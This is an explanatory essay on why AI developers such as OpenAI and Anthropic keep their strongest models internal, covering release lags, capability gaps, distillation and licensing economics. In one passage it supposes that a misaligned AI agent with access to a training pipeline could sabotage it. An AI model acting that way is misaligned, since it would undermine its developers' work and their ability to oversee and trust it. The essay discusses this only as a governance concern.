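# Why AI Developers Keep Their Strongest Models Internal

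## What does it mean to keep a model internal?

An AI model is internal as long as its developer's staff or automated systems can use it and outside customers cannot. The model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, together with the software that runs them. The companies that train the strongest models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, earn money by letting customers use them. They also use the models themselves, mostly to write code and do research, and their staff get a new model first. Customers sometimes get access within weeks, but sometimes they get only a restricted version or nothing.

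By late November 2026, people inside Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to stop releasing their most capable models and reserve them for internal use, according to more than two dozen unnamed sources in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). An OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Accounts from unnamed insiders are decent evidence that this debate is happening, but they are a poor basis for predicting its outcome.

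### From training run to product

The first step in training a model is pretraining. Engineers cut an enormous body of text and code into tokens (short words or fragments of longer ones) and adjust the model's parameters until it predicts each token well from the ones before it. This takes compute, meaning chips and time on them, and nobody can get much more of it quickly. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gave the time it takes to build data centres as one reason why training runs had stopped growing for a while.

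At the end of pretraining, the model continues text fluently but is not yet much of a product. The developer can already measure it, though. Suppose that, in a text of $N$ tokens, the model gave probability $p_i$ to the token that came at position $i$. Its perplexity on that text is $\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \ln p_i\right)$. A perplexity of 8 means the model's average uncertainty was equal to that of a choice among eight equally likely tokens, so lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed perplexity as a common measure for all developers. He published OpenAI's figures, while acknowledging that they give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands.

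Later training turns the predictor into something people would pay for. The developer finetunes the model on examples of good answers and then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and earns a reward when an attempt passes a test. This later training adds much of a model's value. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noticed that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same in Pachocki's figures, although almost three years separate them. He concluded that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came after pretraining. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, which Mowshowitz doubts but allows is possible. If Mowshowitz is right, a developer could have a much better pretrained model than any competitor's and still have nothing ready to sell.

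Testing and internal use come next, and they overlap. For example, before Anthropic opened Claude Mythos Preview to wide use by its own staff, it set aside 24 hours to stress-test the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its makers intend. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites that window as an example of internal governance, and quotes Anthropic's statement that staff used the model widely during the later stages of its own development. Anthropic had the model available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it in April 2026, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues).

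At this stage a developer can use the model for almost anything the company does: engineering, research, producing training data, evaluating other models. These uses are all inference, which means running a trained model to produce outputs. Inference takes compute, just as training does. Running the model for customers is called serving, and the company's researchers can't use a chip while it is serving customers. The developer can also train another model, the student, on the outputs of the first, the teacher. This is called distillation, and it can produce a cheaper model with much of the teacher's ability.

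The developer may then offer limited access, in which only chosen customers can use the model. In March 2026, Fortune (2026) reported on a leaked draft announcement in which Anthropic planned to start with a small group of early-access users. Anthropic called the model expensive to run and not yet ready for general release, and warned of serious cybersecurity risks. It later launched Project Glasswing, a collaborative effort to secure critical software, and gave invited organisations access to the model through it. Limited access lets a developer observe how outsiders use the model, and perhaps earn revenue, while still choosing who those outsiders are.

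General release means that any paying customer, or the public, can use the model. For the Mythos line it came in June, with a model named Claude Fable 5. The usual channel for businesses is an API, an interface through which a customer's software sends requests to the model and for which the customer pays by the number of tokens processed. The customer never receives the weights, so the developer can still block some requests, cap usage, raise the price or switch the model off. (With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, it gives up most of that control.)

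A model's outputs do leave the company, and a competitor can also use them for distillation. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes Anthropic's test for a successful distillation attack. The attacker must gather roughly 10,000 transcripts or more, and the student model trained on them must show a real improvement on coding, cyber-offence and biology tests that Anthropic considers high-risk.

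A model's release lag is the time from its first internal use to its general release. This can be hard to measure, as the Mythos case shows, because staff were using Mythos Preview before April, but the model anyone could buy in June was a different one, Fable 5.

### Holding back by degrees

A developer withholds a model it could sell when it delays, restricts or forgoes general release, whatever the reason. In the extreme case, it never sells the model. It also has five milder options, which it can combine.

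A developer that keeps a model internal can still release it later. Anthropic had said that Mythos was too dangerous for the general public. At the end of May, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026) reported that the company expected to offer all customers models with comparable cyber skills within weeks, because it had made quick progress on safeguards.

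A developer can release a weaker version of its strongest model. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, which Anthropic described in the model's system card as the most capable model it had trained. But Fable 5's classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous material, block more. This makes it weaker on the blocked subjects, though a customer with an ordinary programming job would presumably notice little difference.

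It can sell to fewer customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5 itself, which in August was still available only by invitation through Glasswing.

A developer can limit access to a model by charging more or rationing use. While GPT-5 was OpenAI's flagship, Nesov, in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, expected the company to release a bigger model fairly soon but restrict it heavily through price or rate limits, because too few of Nvidia's newer server racks were running to serve a large model to everybody.

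A developer can also hide part of a model's output. Since o1, released in September 2024, OpenAI's reasoning models have produced long chains of reasoning before they answer. Customers pay for these tokens but see at most a summary of them. The full reasoning would be excellent training data for a rival trying to distill the model.

One arrangement now under discussion combines several of these. As *Stop training new models* in Business Today summarised it, a company would let outsiders use a model through enterprise, scientific and mathematical applications instead of releasing its full capabilities. Customers would benefit from the model through a narrower product, without getting unrestricted use of it.

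Selling a smaller model does not by itself show that a developer is keeping a stronger one internal. Anthropic (2026) describes Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a faster, lower-cost complement to Claude Opus 5.5, and customers can buy either.

### Unfinished or withheld?

The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spend months inside the company before release while staff test and refine them, according to *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers. This testing and refinement does not count as withholding, which begins when a developer could sell the model it has but doesn't.

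Even for the developer, it is hard to distinguish an unfinished model from a withheld one, because whether a model is ready to sell depends partly on what the developer is deciding at the same time, such as how many people to assign to safeguards and how many chips to reserve for serving. Anthropic held Mythos back from general release until the Fable 5 safeguards were ready. Until then, Mythos could accurately be called either an unfinished product or a finished model that Anthropic withheld for lack of safeguards.

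From the outside it is harder still. Take the model that Anthropic calls Model 2, which it disclosed in its risk report of August 2026. Staff used it heavily for coding, data generation and agentic work (long tasks that a model carries out largely by itself), and Anthropic found it noticeably better than its predecessors for many internal purposes. It had no plans to release it, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). There are at least three accounts of why:

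- Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions of models that it does not intend to release, and that Model 2 is one of these.
- The OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes the decision to increased concern about misalignment and cybersecurity. But software wrote that summary from a news article, and it may simply have run together two items that appeared in the same story.
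- Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought several reasons plausible: Model 2 could be highly specialised for internal tasks, or too dangerous to release, or Anthropic might worry that it would speed up other developers.

Mowshowitz's own guess was that Anthropic chose not to spend effort on giving Model 2 broad skills. He pointed out that it is only slightly ahead of Mythos 5 on Anthropic's general capability index but well ahead on a test of how far it can substitute for the company's researchers. If he is right, Model 2 is something like an in-house tool, and "withheld" is a poor word for it. More than one of his explanations could be true, however.

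To settle a case like this, an outsider would need to know whether the developer ever planned to sell the model, how much it would cost to serve, and what the test results were. Developers rarely have to publish any of that. California's frontier AI transparency law, SB 53, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI both touch on internal use, but Charnock and colleagues note that neither specifies what a developer should make public about it. Developers also have ordinary business reasons to keep quiet, since competitors can learn about their strategy from news of a training run or a shift in compute. Even a full disclosure would be hard to verify without access to the model.

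A developer's motive for keeping a model internal is the hardest part to check. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has cited the delay of Mythos among the decisions he offers as evidence of his company's good faith. In the same exchange, which Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei granted that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for each one.

### Internal use and exclusive use

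People often confuse the claim that a developer uses its best model internally with the claim that nobody else can use that model. The first is close to a truism and is little evidence of withholding. OpenAI's research team, for instance, used its coding model Codex to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases, and Codex is a product. Anthropic used Mythos 5 heavily inside the company during the same months in which invited customers had it. Both claims are true only of Model 2.

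Most earlier writers used "internal deployment" to mean use exclusively by the organisation that developed the model. Charnock and colleagues reject that definition. They count a model as internally deployed if it does work that shapes the developer's own research, development or infrastructure, whether or not customers can use it too, and they prefer to call models that only the developer uses "unreleased models". Their definition suits their purpose, because a misaligned AI agent with access to a training pipeline can sabotage it whether or not the same model is on sale. A question about incentives, however, requires explaining why developers keep a model exclusively for their own use.

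A company can sell a model while its own researchers use it, so the speed-up those researchers get is not by itself a reason to keep the model off the market. It becomes one if customers would occupy chips that the researchers need, or if the customers include competitors whose research would also speed up. A commentary in AI Frontiers makes the second argument, questioning why a company would give competitors the tools that accelerate its own research. The commentary also mentions Gemini for Google, an internal-only coding assistant for Google's engineers that was trained on proprietary data. Google probably keeps this model internal because of that data, since a company is unlikely to want outsiders querying a model trained on its private material.

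Developers have four common commercial and technical reasons to withhold a model. It may be worth more as a tool for their own research than as a product. Serving it may take more compute than customers will pay for. Developers may do better by distilling it into cheaper models and selling those. Finally, selling access would let rivals train their own models on its answers. Developers also give safety reasons, chiefly that a model could help attackers or that they cannot yet control it well enough.

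The pressures to release a model are mostly about money and time. Sales pay for the chips that the next model needs. Customers who cannot buy one company's best model may settle for a rival's. An unsold model also loses value as competitors catch up.

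## How far ahead of released models are internal ones?

If the reasons to withhold have been getting stronger, both the release lag and the capability gap should have grown. The capability gap is the difference in measured ability, on one date, between a developer's best internal model and its best released one. This gap can grow even while the developer shortens its release lag.

Write $I(t)$ for the score of the best internal model in month $t$, and suppose the developer releases every model exactly $L$ months after staff first use it. Customers then have today what staff had $L$ months ago, so the gap is

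$$G(t) = I(t) - I(t-L).$$

If scores rise by a steady $v$ points a month and a developer holds each model for $L$ months before release, its internal models are $vL$ points ahead of its released ones. A developer that gains 1 point a month and releases its models after 6 months has a gap of 6 points. If it later gains 4 points a month and releases after 3 months, the gap doubles to 12 points even though the lag has halved. At the old pace, gaining those 12 points would have taken a year.

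Real progress comes in jumps, so the gap opens when staff get a better model and narrows when customers get that model or one about as good. A gap measured in March may be gone by July. Models that a developer never releases have no release lag, so an average of known lags leaves them out, but they still count in full towards the gap. For example, a developer could release every product within six weeks and still keep its best model internal.

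### Two long lags at OpenAI

*How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* describes two long lags from the years when OpenAI was well ahead of its competitors. Buck and Anders wrote it in the spring of 2026 for the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it in March 2023. It kept o1, its first reasoning model, secret for about ten months, counting from November 2023, when an internal project known as Q* already existed, to o1's release in September 2024.

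Neither count starts at the model's first internal use. GPT-4's seven months include safety testing and the later training that turned a text predictor into a product. The problem is worse for o1, because in November 2023 Q* may have been a promising method with some early results, and staff may not yet have had a model they could use. Both figures are better read as upper limits on how long OpenAI had something it could have sold.

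Between those two dates, in June 2024, OpenAI's then chief technology officer, Mira Murati, told Fortune that the models in OpenAI's labs were "not that far ahead of what the public has access to for free". In *OpenAI CTO dampens expectations of radically improved AI models*, The Decoder took this to mean that no big improvement was coming soon. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, saw it as confirmation that the technology had reached a plateau, and accused OpenAI of bluffing.

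By Buck and Anders's dating, Q* was at least seven months old when Murati spoke, and o1 was three months from release. They call o1 much better than earlier models in some areas. Murati may still have believed what she said. OpenAI had only just begun training its next frontier model, so it probably had no larger successor to GPT-4 internally, and she may have considered the reasoning work an experiment or too narrow to count. But anyone who relied on her statement to judge OpenAI's internal progress in mathematics would have been badly wrong by September, which is why a general assurance from an executive is weak evidence about the gap in any particular field.

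OpenAI was more open about its next well-known case, disclosing the gap while it still existed. In July 2025 it announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and its researchers said they did not plan to release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months.

### Claude Mythos Preview

The Mythos case has better dates than the earlier ones. hugobowne's *Claude Mythos Preview*, a set of notes on Anthropic's documentation, dates the first internal deployment of an early version to 24 February 2026. On 7 April, Anthropic published *System Card: Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), which describes the model's test results and behaviour, and began giving access to selected partners. General release came in June, in the form of Fable 5. The lag was six weeks to limited access and between three and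 four months to general release, so its length depends on what "released" means. In its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic called it the best-aligned model "that we have released to date", when most customers could not use it.

To estimate the gap one needs a common scale. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index or ECI. Anthropic calculates its own version, which includes internal benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's. A LessWrong post, *Over eight months of progress in two*, takes rough values from Anthropic's graph: about 153 for Claude Opus 4.6, which went on sale on 5 February, and about 161 for Mythos Preview. Before then Anthropic's models had been gaining 15.7 points a year. At that rate 8 points take

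$$\frac{8}{15.7}\times 12 \approx 6 \text{ months}.$$

The "eight months" in the post's title seems to come from a second method. Anthropic also fitted one line to its scores up to Opus 4.6 and another from there on. The second line rises by 67.4 points a year, 4.28 times as fast as the first, so two months of progress at the new rate equals about eight and a half months at the old one. The two methods don't quite agree, because the new rate would give a gain of about 11 points in two months and the graph shows about 8. Six months is the safer figure because it depends only on the two scores, while the steeper line depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview itself.

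Nineteen days after Anthropic released Opus 4.6 to customers, its staff had a model that was ahead of it by roughly six months of progress at the earlier pace, though this early version may have been somewhat weaker than the one Anthropic evaluated in April. The new model's release lag was ordinary, and shorter than GPT-4's. The gap between the internal and released models was wide because the new model was such a large improvement.

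The gap then closed unevenly. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic released Opus 4.8, a coding-focused model, on 28 May. Opus 4.8 was still far behind Mythos Preview on tests of skills such as writing software exploits. According to Anthropic's June 2026 system card, Mythos 5 scored far above Opus 4.8 on these tests and only modestly above Mythos Preview. Fable 5, with its stricter classifiers, then closed most of the gap for ordinary programming but much less of it for offensive security work.

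### Model 2

Anthropic's next disclosure described a much smaller gap, at least as reported. Its August risk report covers the period up to 15 July 2026 and describes two internal models. Model 1 is broadly similar to the Mythos models, and Anthropic did not expect to deploy it widely even inside the company. Anthropic used Model 2 heavily and had no plans to release it.

Mowshowitz reports that Model 2 is 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on Anthropic's version of the index, or about a month of progress at the old rate. He also gives scores for the test of how far a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers: 62.8% for Model 2, 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Fable 5 shares its weights with Mythos 5, so except on blocked subjects, these are also the best available figures for Model 2's lead over what any customer could buy.

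Model 2 leads Mythos 5 by 12.5 percentage points on this test, which looks much more impressive than a lead of one month, but it leads Mythos 5's predecessor, Mythos Preview, by only 8. Anthropic considered Mythos 5 the more capable model overall, so either it was worse than Mythos Preview at this kind of work, or differences of four or five points on this test don't mean much.

The tests may also no longer work at this level. Axios quotes Anthropic as less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete task-based evaluations no longer register increases in ability. The true lead could therefore be larger than 1.5 points. Mowshowitz thinks it is, and presumes that Model 2 is several releases ahead for internal purposes. He argues that Anthropic chose to compare it with the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, which was itself worth several releases.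 The choice of comparison is weak evidence for this, particularly as Anthropic made the comparison to say that Model 2's improvement was not that large.

Anthropic's statements about its internal use of Model 2 also point to a modest improvement, since staff used it for the same things as Mythos 5. Nothing suggests that Model 2 could do a kind of work that Mythos 5 could not do at all.

### The mathematics models, and the cases side by side

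The most striking evidence from late 2026 comes from mathematics. In October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from a model it had not released, under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Mills still described the model as unreleased on 24 November. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used an unreleased research version of Claude to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. Exame (2026), a Brazilian magazine, reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities said they had verified the proof. Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and Mathlib is its library of formal mathematics.

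A checked proof is much better evidence of ability than an insider's impression, but it doesn't show how large the gap is. To measure that, someone would have to repeat the attempt with the best released Claude, using the same expert help and the same amount of compute.

| Model | Earliest known internal date | General release | Release lag | Gap over best released model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
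| GPT-4 | Pretraining finished about August 2022 | March 2023 | About 7 months | No figure | Buck and Anders |
| o1 | Q* existed by November 2023 | September 2024 | About 10 months | No figure | Buck and Anders |
| OpenAI's olympiad model | July 2025 | None planned for several months | Unknown | No figure | OpenAI's announcement |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | June 2026, as Fable 5 | 3 to 4 months | About 8 index points (6 months at the old pace) | hugobowne; *Over eight months of progress in two* |
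| Model 2 | By 15 July 2026 | None planned | None to measure | About 1.5 index points (1 month) | Mowshowitz |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | By October 2026 | None by 24 November | At least several weeks | No figure | Mills |
| Research version of Claude | By November 2026 | None by 24 November | Unknown | No figure | Mills |

The lag column doesn't show a reliable trend, because GPT-4's lag starts at the end of pretraining and Mythos Preview's starts at internal deployment. Mythos Preview's lag would be longer if it were also measured from the end of pretraining, and some of the apparent shortening since 2023 would disappear.

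These cases also all come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which chose to make most of them public. That biases the table in two directions. A developer has good reason to announce a model that wins a medal or settles a famous conjecture, but little reason to mention one that staff used for five uneventful weeks before it went on sale, so the typical gap is probably smaller than these examples suggest. But a developer that wanted to protect a large advantage would keep it secret, so the table would not include it. The public knows about only a couple of the exploratory models that Anthropic mentioned to Axios.

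### OpenAI's log-perplexity series

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published scores for its models from GPT-3.5 to its latest internal work, the closest any developer has come to offering a continuous record. The measure is log-perplexity, $\ell$, which is the model's average surprise per token. Like perplexity, it falls as models improve. Pachocki calculated it on part of OpenAI's codebase that he held out from training so that the models could not have memorised it.

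GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model scored about 0.76 and began to solve open problems in mathematics that OpenAI's researchers had been giving to successive models for more than a year. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, $e^{-\ell}$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities a model assigned to the correct next tokens, which is 37% for GPT-3.5, 40% for GPT-4 and 47% for the later model. These are averages over a great many tokens, and most tokens in a program are easy to guess, so much of any improvement has to come from the hard ones.

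Mowshowitz sees a huge improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 in Pachocki's chart, and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and OpenAI's next internal model. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 five days before the chart appeared, so the second gap is between a product and an internal model. The model that scored 0.76 is presumably the unreleased one behind the mathematics manuscripts, though Pachocki identifies it only by its score in his text. OpenAI could have since built a product on the same pretrained model.

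Unlike with Mythos Preview, we can't convert that last step into months, because the score hasn't changed at a steady pace. It was nearly flat between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then fell steeply in 2026. Pachocki attributes the fall mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and in smaller part to automation. Even a small gap would represent years of progress at the 2023 to 2025 pace, but might represent only a few months or less at the 2026 pace.

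Microsoft tested the pretrained version of its model MAI-2 on the same data, with the same tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), and got 0.819. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, put that in the same range as the pretrained model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A score of 0.76 is about 0.06 lower, roughly three-quarters of the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. That would be a large step by historical standards, if drops at different points on the scale are comparable.

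The scores may not reflect how much the models improved. Some of the text is unpredictable, so there is a floor below which no model can score, and nobody knows where it is. Pachocki expects smaller drops to go with larger gains in intelligence as scores approach that floor. The tokenizer also changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the chart may not correct for this. A tokenizer that cuts text into fewer, longer pieces makes each piece harder to guess, so a better model can end up with the same score per token. This could account for part of the flat stretch. Suleyman suggests dividing by the number of bytes instead of tokens, which would remove the problem.

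Log-perplexity covers only pretraining, which is a more serious limitation for measuring the gap. Pachocki acknowledges that letting a model reason before it answers makes it drastically more capable without changing its score, and that nobody cares about predicting tokens for its own sake. A model with a poor score but excellent later training can outperform one with a good score and little later training. Mowshowitz doubts how much of the jump in mathematics Pachocki can credit to lower log-perplexity, since nearly everything about these models was improving at once.

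### Has the gap been widening?

In the spring of 2026, Buck and Anders thought that competition had shortened release lags. They wrote that companies now tend to release models fairly soon after training and evaluating them, and that OpenAI probably could no longer hold back a leading model for seven months. They guessed that working inside an AI company was about as useful as seeing two and a half months into the future. That figure is Buck's personal estimate, and it resembles the median view of the company staff he had asked. It covers all the information that might help with AI safety, including how companies train their models and how their managers behave, so it doesn't measure a release lag or a capability gap.

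Later events partly support Buck and Anders. They believed that Anthropic had no plans to release Mythos, but within weeks Fable 5 was on sale. However, their argument applies to models that a company intends to sell, and Model 2 was never meant for sale. They also recognized that two months of inside information would be worth far more if progress sped up, which corresponds to $vL$ in the formula above. So the gap could have grown even if they were right about lags.

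Mills's unnamed sources said in late November that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale. Anthropic's gap in index scores had shrunk from about 8 points in the spring to about 1.5 in July, and there are no comparable scores for the autumn. The mathematical results and the last step in OpenAI's chart both suggest that the gap had widened again by late November. They are stronger evidence than the sources' claim, which included no measurement.

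The size of the gap also depends on which released models the insiders had in mind, because those were improving too. On 17 November, a week before Mills's article, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol for professional use and for building into other products, according to Exame, and on 23 November it began adding a conversational version of Sol to ChatGPT. Earlier in the autumn it had postponed GPT-6.1 Astra, citing safety. Customers never got GPT-6.1, but they had its successor before the end of November, so holding it back need not have left them any further behind. Comparing the internal models with those on sale in October would have shown a wider gap than making the comparison on the day the article came out.

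## When does a firm gain more by using a technology than by selling it?

A developer that keeps its best model internal gives up what customers would have paid for it, so it has to gain something worth more. Economists analyzed this trade-off well before modern AI, while studying why manufacturers license their production processes to other companies.

By the 1990s, large chemical and semiconductor companies were earning substantial sums by licensing technology to potential competitors. The traditional view had been that an inventor profits most by making the product rather than licensing the technology, because a licensee keeps part of the profit, contracts over technical knowledge are expensive to write, and the licensee may become a competitor. *Licensing the Market for Technology* (Arora and Fosfuri, 1999) explained why companies license anyway by comparing two effects a licence has on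 the licensor's profit.

Licence revenue is the part of the licensee's profit that the licensor manages to collect, less the cost of making the deal and transferring the technology. Rent dissipation is the profit that the licensor loses because selling its technology strengthens its competitors. A firm sells when

$$\sigma\pi_L - F > \pi_0 - \pi_1.$$

On the left, $\pi_L$ is the licensee's profit, $\sigma$ is the share of it that the licensor collects (between 0 and 1), and $F$ is the cost of the deal. On the right, $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ are the licensor's profits from its own products before and after it sells the licence.

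Suppose a developer would earn 30 from selling access to a model but lose 20 because the sales would strengthen its rivals. Selling would leave it 10 better off, so it sells. If stronger rivals would instead cost it 45, selling would leave it 15 worse off, and it should keep the model internal even though customers are willing to pay 30.

Selling access through an API is safer for the seller than licensing a chemical process. Arora and Fosfuri assume the licensee pays a fixed sum up front and then produces as much as it likes. An API customer pays for every token, so its costs rise with its sales, while the developer pays only the cost of running the model for its own product. This makes the customer a weaker competitor than a licensee with the same technology would be. The developer also keeps control of the model, whereas a company largely loses control of a process it has handed over.

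There is some direct evidence of rent dissipation. *I Never Promised You a Rose Garden*, an empirical study of licensing contracts, found that companies that licensed valuable technology gained market share more slowly, and that licensors asked for stronger payment terms to make up for it. This is only a correlation, and companies that already expected to lose market share may have been more eager to license.

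### A second supplier

Arora and Fosfuri's main result is that the comparison changes when more than one firm owns a suitable technology. Let $\pi(N)$ be each firm's profit when $N$ firms make the same product. If a licensor can collect all of its licensee's profit and the deal costs nothing, one licence changes the licensor's profit by

$$2\pi(N+1) - \pi(N),$$

because it now receives the profits of two firms, in a market with one more competitor.

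In the simplest version of the model, with a straight-line demand curve and no production costs, each firm's profit $\pi(N)$ is proportional to $1/(N+1)^2$. A market worth 100 to a monopolist is then worth about 44 to each of two competitors, 25 to each of three and 16 to each of four. Selling one licence would reduce a monopolist's profit from 100 to 89, so it doesn't sell. But one of two competitors would raise its profit from 44 to 50 by selling a licence. The new entrant reduces what both competitors earn from production from 44 to 25, but only the licensor receives a licence fee.

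The competitor can do the same. If each sells one licence, each ends up with 32. That is less than the 44 each had when neither was selling, but more than the 25 either would get by not selling while the other sold. Both therefore sell and end up worse off. Arora and Fosfuri note that this gives technology owners a reason to collude in restricting licences.

In a two-developer version of the earlier example, A is the developer that would lose 45 by selling, and B has an equally good model and a similar product business. The assumption is that stronger rivals cost each developer 45 whether A, B or both sell access, since the rivals get an equally good model in every case. A single seller earns 30. If both sell, they undercut each other and earn 10 each. The table shows how much each developer's profit changes compared with neither selling.

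| | B keeps its model | B sells access |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its model** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −45, B: −15 |
| **A sells access** | A: −15, B: −45 | A: −35, B: −35 |

If B keeps its model, A should keep its own, because selling would cost it 15. But if B sells, A loses 45 by withholding and only 35 by selling. Withholding no longer protects A's profit in that case, because A's rivals can get what they need from B. Both firms withholding and both firms selling are therefore stable outcomes, and Arora and Fosfuri find the same thing for some values in their model. A's better choice depends on what it expects B to do. With these numbers, A does better by selling if it thinks B is more than 60% likely to sell.

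In the milder case, where stronger rivals cost each developer only 20, selling is better for A regardless of what B does. A gains 10 if it alone sells, and if B is also selling, A loses 10 by selling and 20 by not selling.

B is much more likely to sell if it has no product business to protect, because it would earn money from access and lose nothing to the rivals it supplied. Arora and Fosfuri show that, in a market with two technology owners, replacing one manufacturer with a pure research laboratory makes the remaining manufacturer license more. A single firm that loses little by selling can be enough to lead all the others to sell too.

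*The Licensing Dilemma* (Fosfuri, 2006) tested these ideas on large chemical companies and 107 chemical products, using licences from 1986 to 1996. Companies licensed more as the number of rivals able to supply the same process rose to about six. An increase from none to five raised the rate of licensing by about 50%. Beyond six, the rate fell. Fosfuri had predicted this decline because many suppliers bid the price down until it no longer covers the cost of a deal. Companies also licensed about 40% less when their own share of the product market rose from 5% to 10%. The direction of both effects probably holds for AI, but the number six should not be applied there because the products, costs and contracts are all different.

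Some AI suppliers, including developers of open-weight models, are less worried about rent dissipation than OpenAI or Anthropic. Licence revenue alone doesn't seem to explain why a developer would give a model away. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) estimates that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. In the paper's economic model, the remaining benefits come later, because a developer learns from what others build on its AI model and uses that to improve the next one. These estimates are preliminary and depend on how Jamison and Yu calibrated the costs, but if they are roughly right, a second supplier may appear even where selling access would be unprofitable.

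A 2025 paper by Habibi found that the incentive to release open models may weaken as a model's quality approaches the frontier. So open-weight developers may be reliable suppliers of somewhat worse models but less reliable suppliers of the best. Fosfuri's argument, however, requires the competing technologies to be functionally equivalent. He acknowledges that a company with a better process might still refuse to license it while several others sell inferior ones.

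### Does a narrow lead favour keeping the model?

*When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*, published in the technology newsletter Big Technology in July 2026, applied this kind of reasoning to AI developers, though without the formal model. It argued that one or two developers with a long lead should sell their models at a high margin, and that if several developers are tied, they should sell the best products built on their models. A developer with a narrow lead, which Big Technology thought OpenAI and Anthropic had, might do best to stop selling its strongest model and use it to build products that competitors can't match.

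The advice about a long lead is compatible with Arora and Fosfuri's model, in which a monopolist never licenses, because that monopolist already sells the final product and a licence would only create a competitor. An AI developer with a long lead has potential customers in law, medicine, engineering and many other fields where it sells nothing. Big Technology is right about those customers, because supplying them takes no profit from the developer's own products and they will pay a high price when they have no equally good alternative. Withholding the model from customers that do compete with the developer works best when the lead is long, because they can't get an equally good model elsewhere.

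When developers' models are equally good, selling access earns the least per token, so it makes sense for developers to look for profit in products. They should probably keep selling access too, because any revenue above the cost of serving is worth having, and refusing to sell wouldn't protect their products when rivals can buy an equally good model elsewhere. Those products then have to compete on something other than the model, such as design or customer relationships. Big Technology also expects some of the profit to go to whoever owns the compute.

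The narrow lead is the interesting case, and Big Technology claims only that withholding may be the best move there. What withholding achieves depends on how much worse the next-best model is. Let $D_1$ be the developer's loss if rivals use its best model and $D_2$ its loss if they use the best alternative on the market. Withholding saves only the difference, so the developer should sell when its revenue $R$ satisfies

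$$R > D_1 - D_2.$$

With $R = 30$ and $D_1 = 45$ as before, suppose rivals using the alternative would cost the developer 35. Withholding then saves 10, which is less than $R$, so the developer should sell. If they would cost it only 5, withholding saves 40, and it should keep the model. With revenue fixed, a narrower lead therefore makes withholding less attractive, contrary to Big Technology's suggestion.

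But a narrow lead also reduces revenue, $R$, because customers won't pay much extra for a model that is only slightly better than the next one. A narrow lead therefore favours withholding only if it reduces the price of access faster than it reduces the commercial damage from giving access. That could happen in markets where a slightly better product wins most of the customers. If a coding assistant that succeeds on a few more tasks takes over the market, its developer could earn far more from the assistant than from selling the same small advantage to other assistants. The case for withholding is weak in markets where customers stick with what they know or where a slightly worse product is good enough.

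The developer's lead may also be too short. If it is six months ahead and needs four months to turn its model into a product, it has two months in which nobody can match it. After that, a competitor with an equally good model can build the same product. Unless the developer has gained a lasting advantage by then, such as customers who find it troublesome to switch, keeping the model internal was hardly worth the lost revenue. A better coding model should speed up product development somewhat, but competitors are getting faster with their own models too.

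The kind of product the developer builds also matters. If the developer uses its model to write software that runs without the model, customers never get access to the model and the developer keeps its full advantage. However, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which Big Technology cites as signs of the shift towards products, run on a model whenever someone uses them. A software company can build a competing product with Claude Code much as it could through the API, so selling general tools like these withholds very little. A narrower application, which does one job and refuses others, withholds more but has fewer buyers.

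Big Technology gives another reason to withhold strong models: today's software companies are struggling with old products, stubborn organisations and AI capabilities they haven't learned to use, so developers could beat them with new products. That may be true, but a company that can't use a strong model well isn't much of a threat when it buys one. The argument for withholding depends on customers being able to use the model well, so it applies better to start-ups and other AI developers than to the established companies Big Technology describes.

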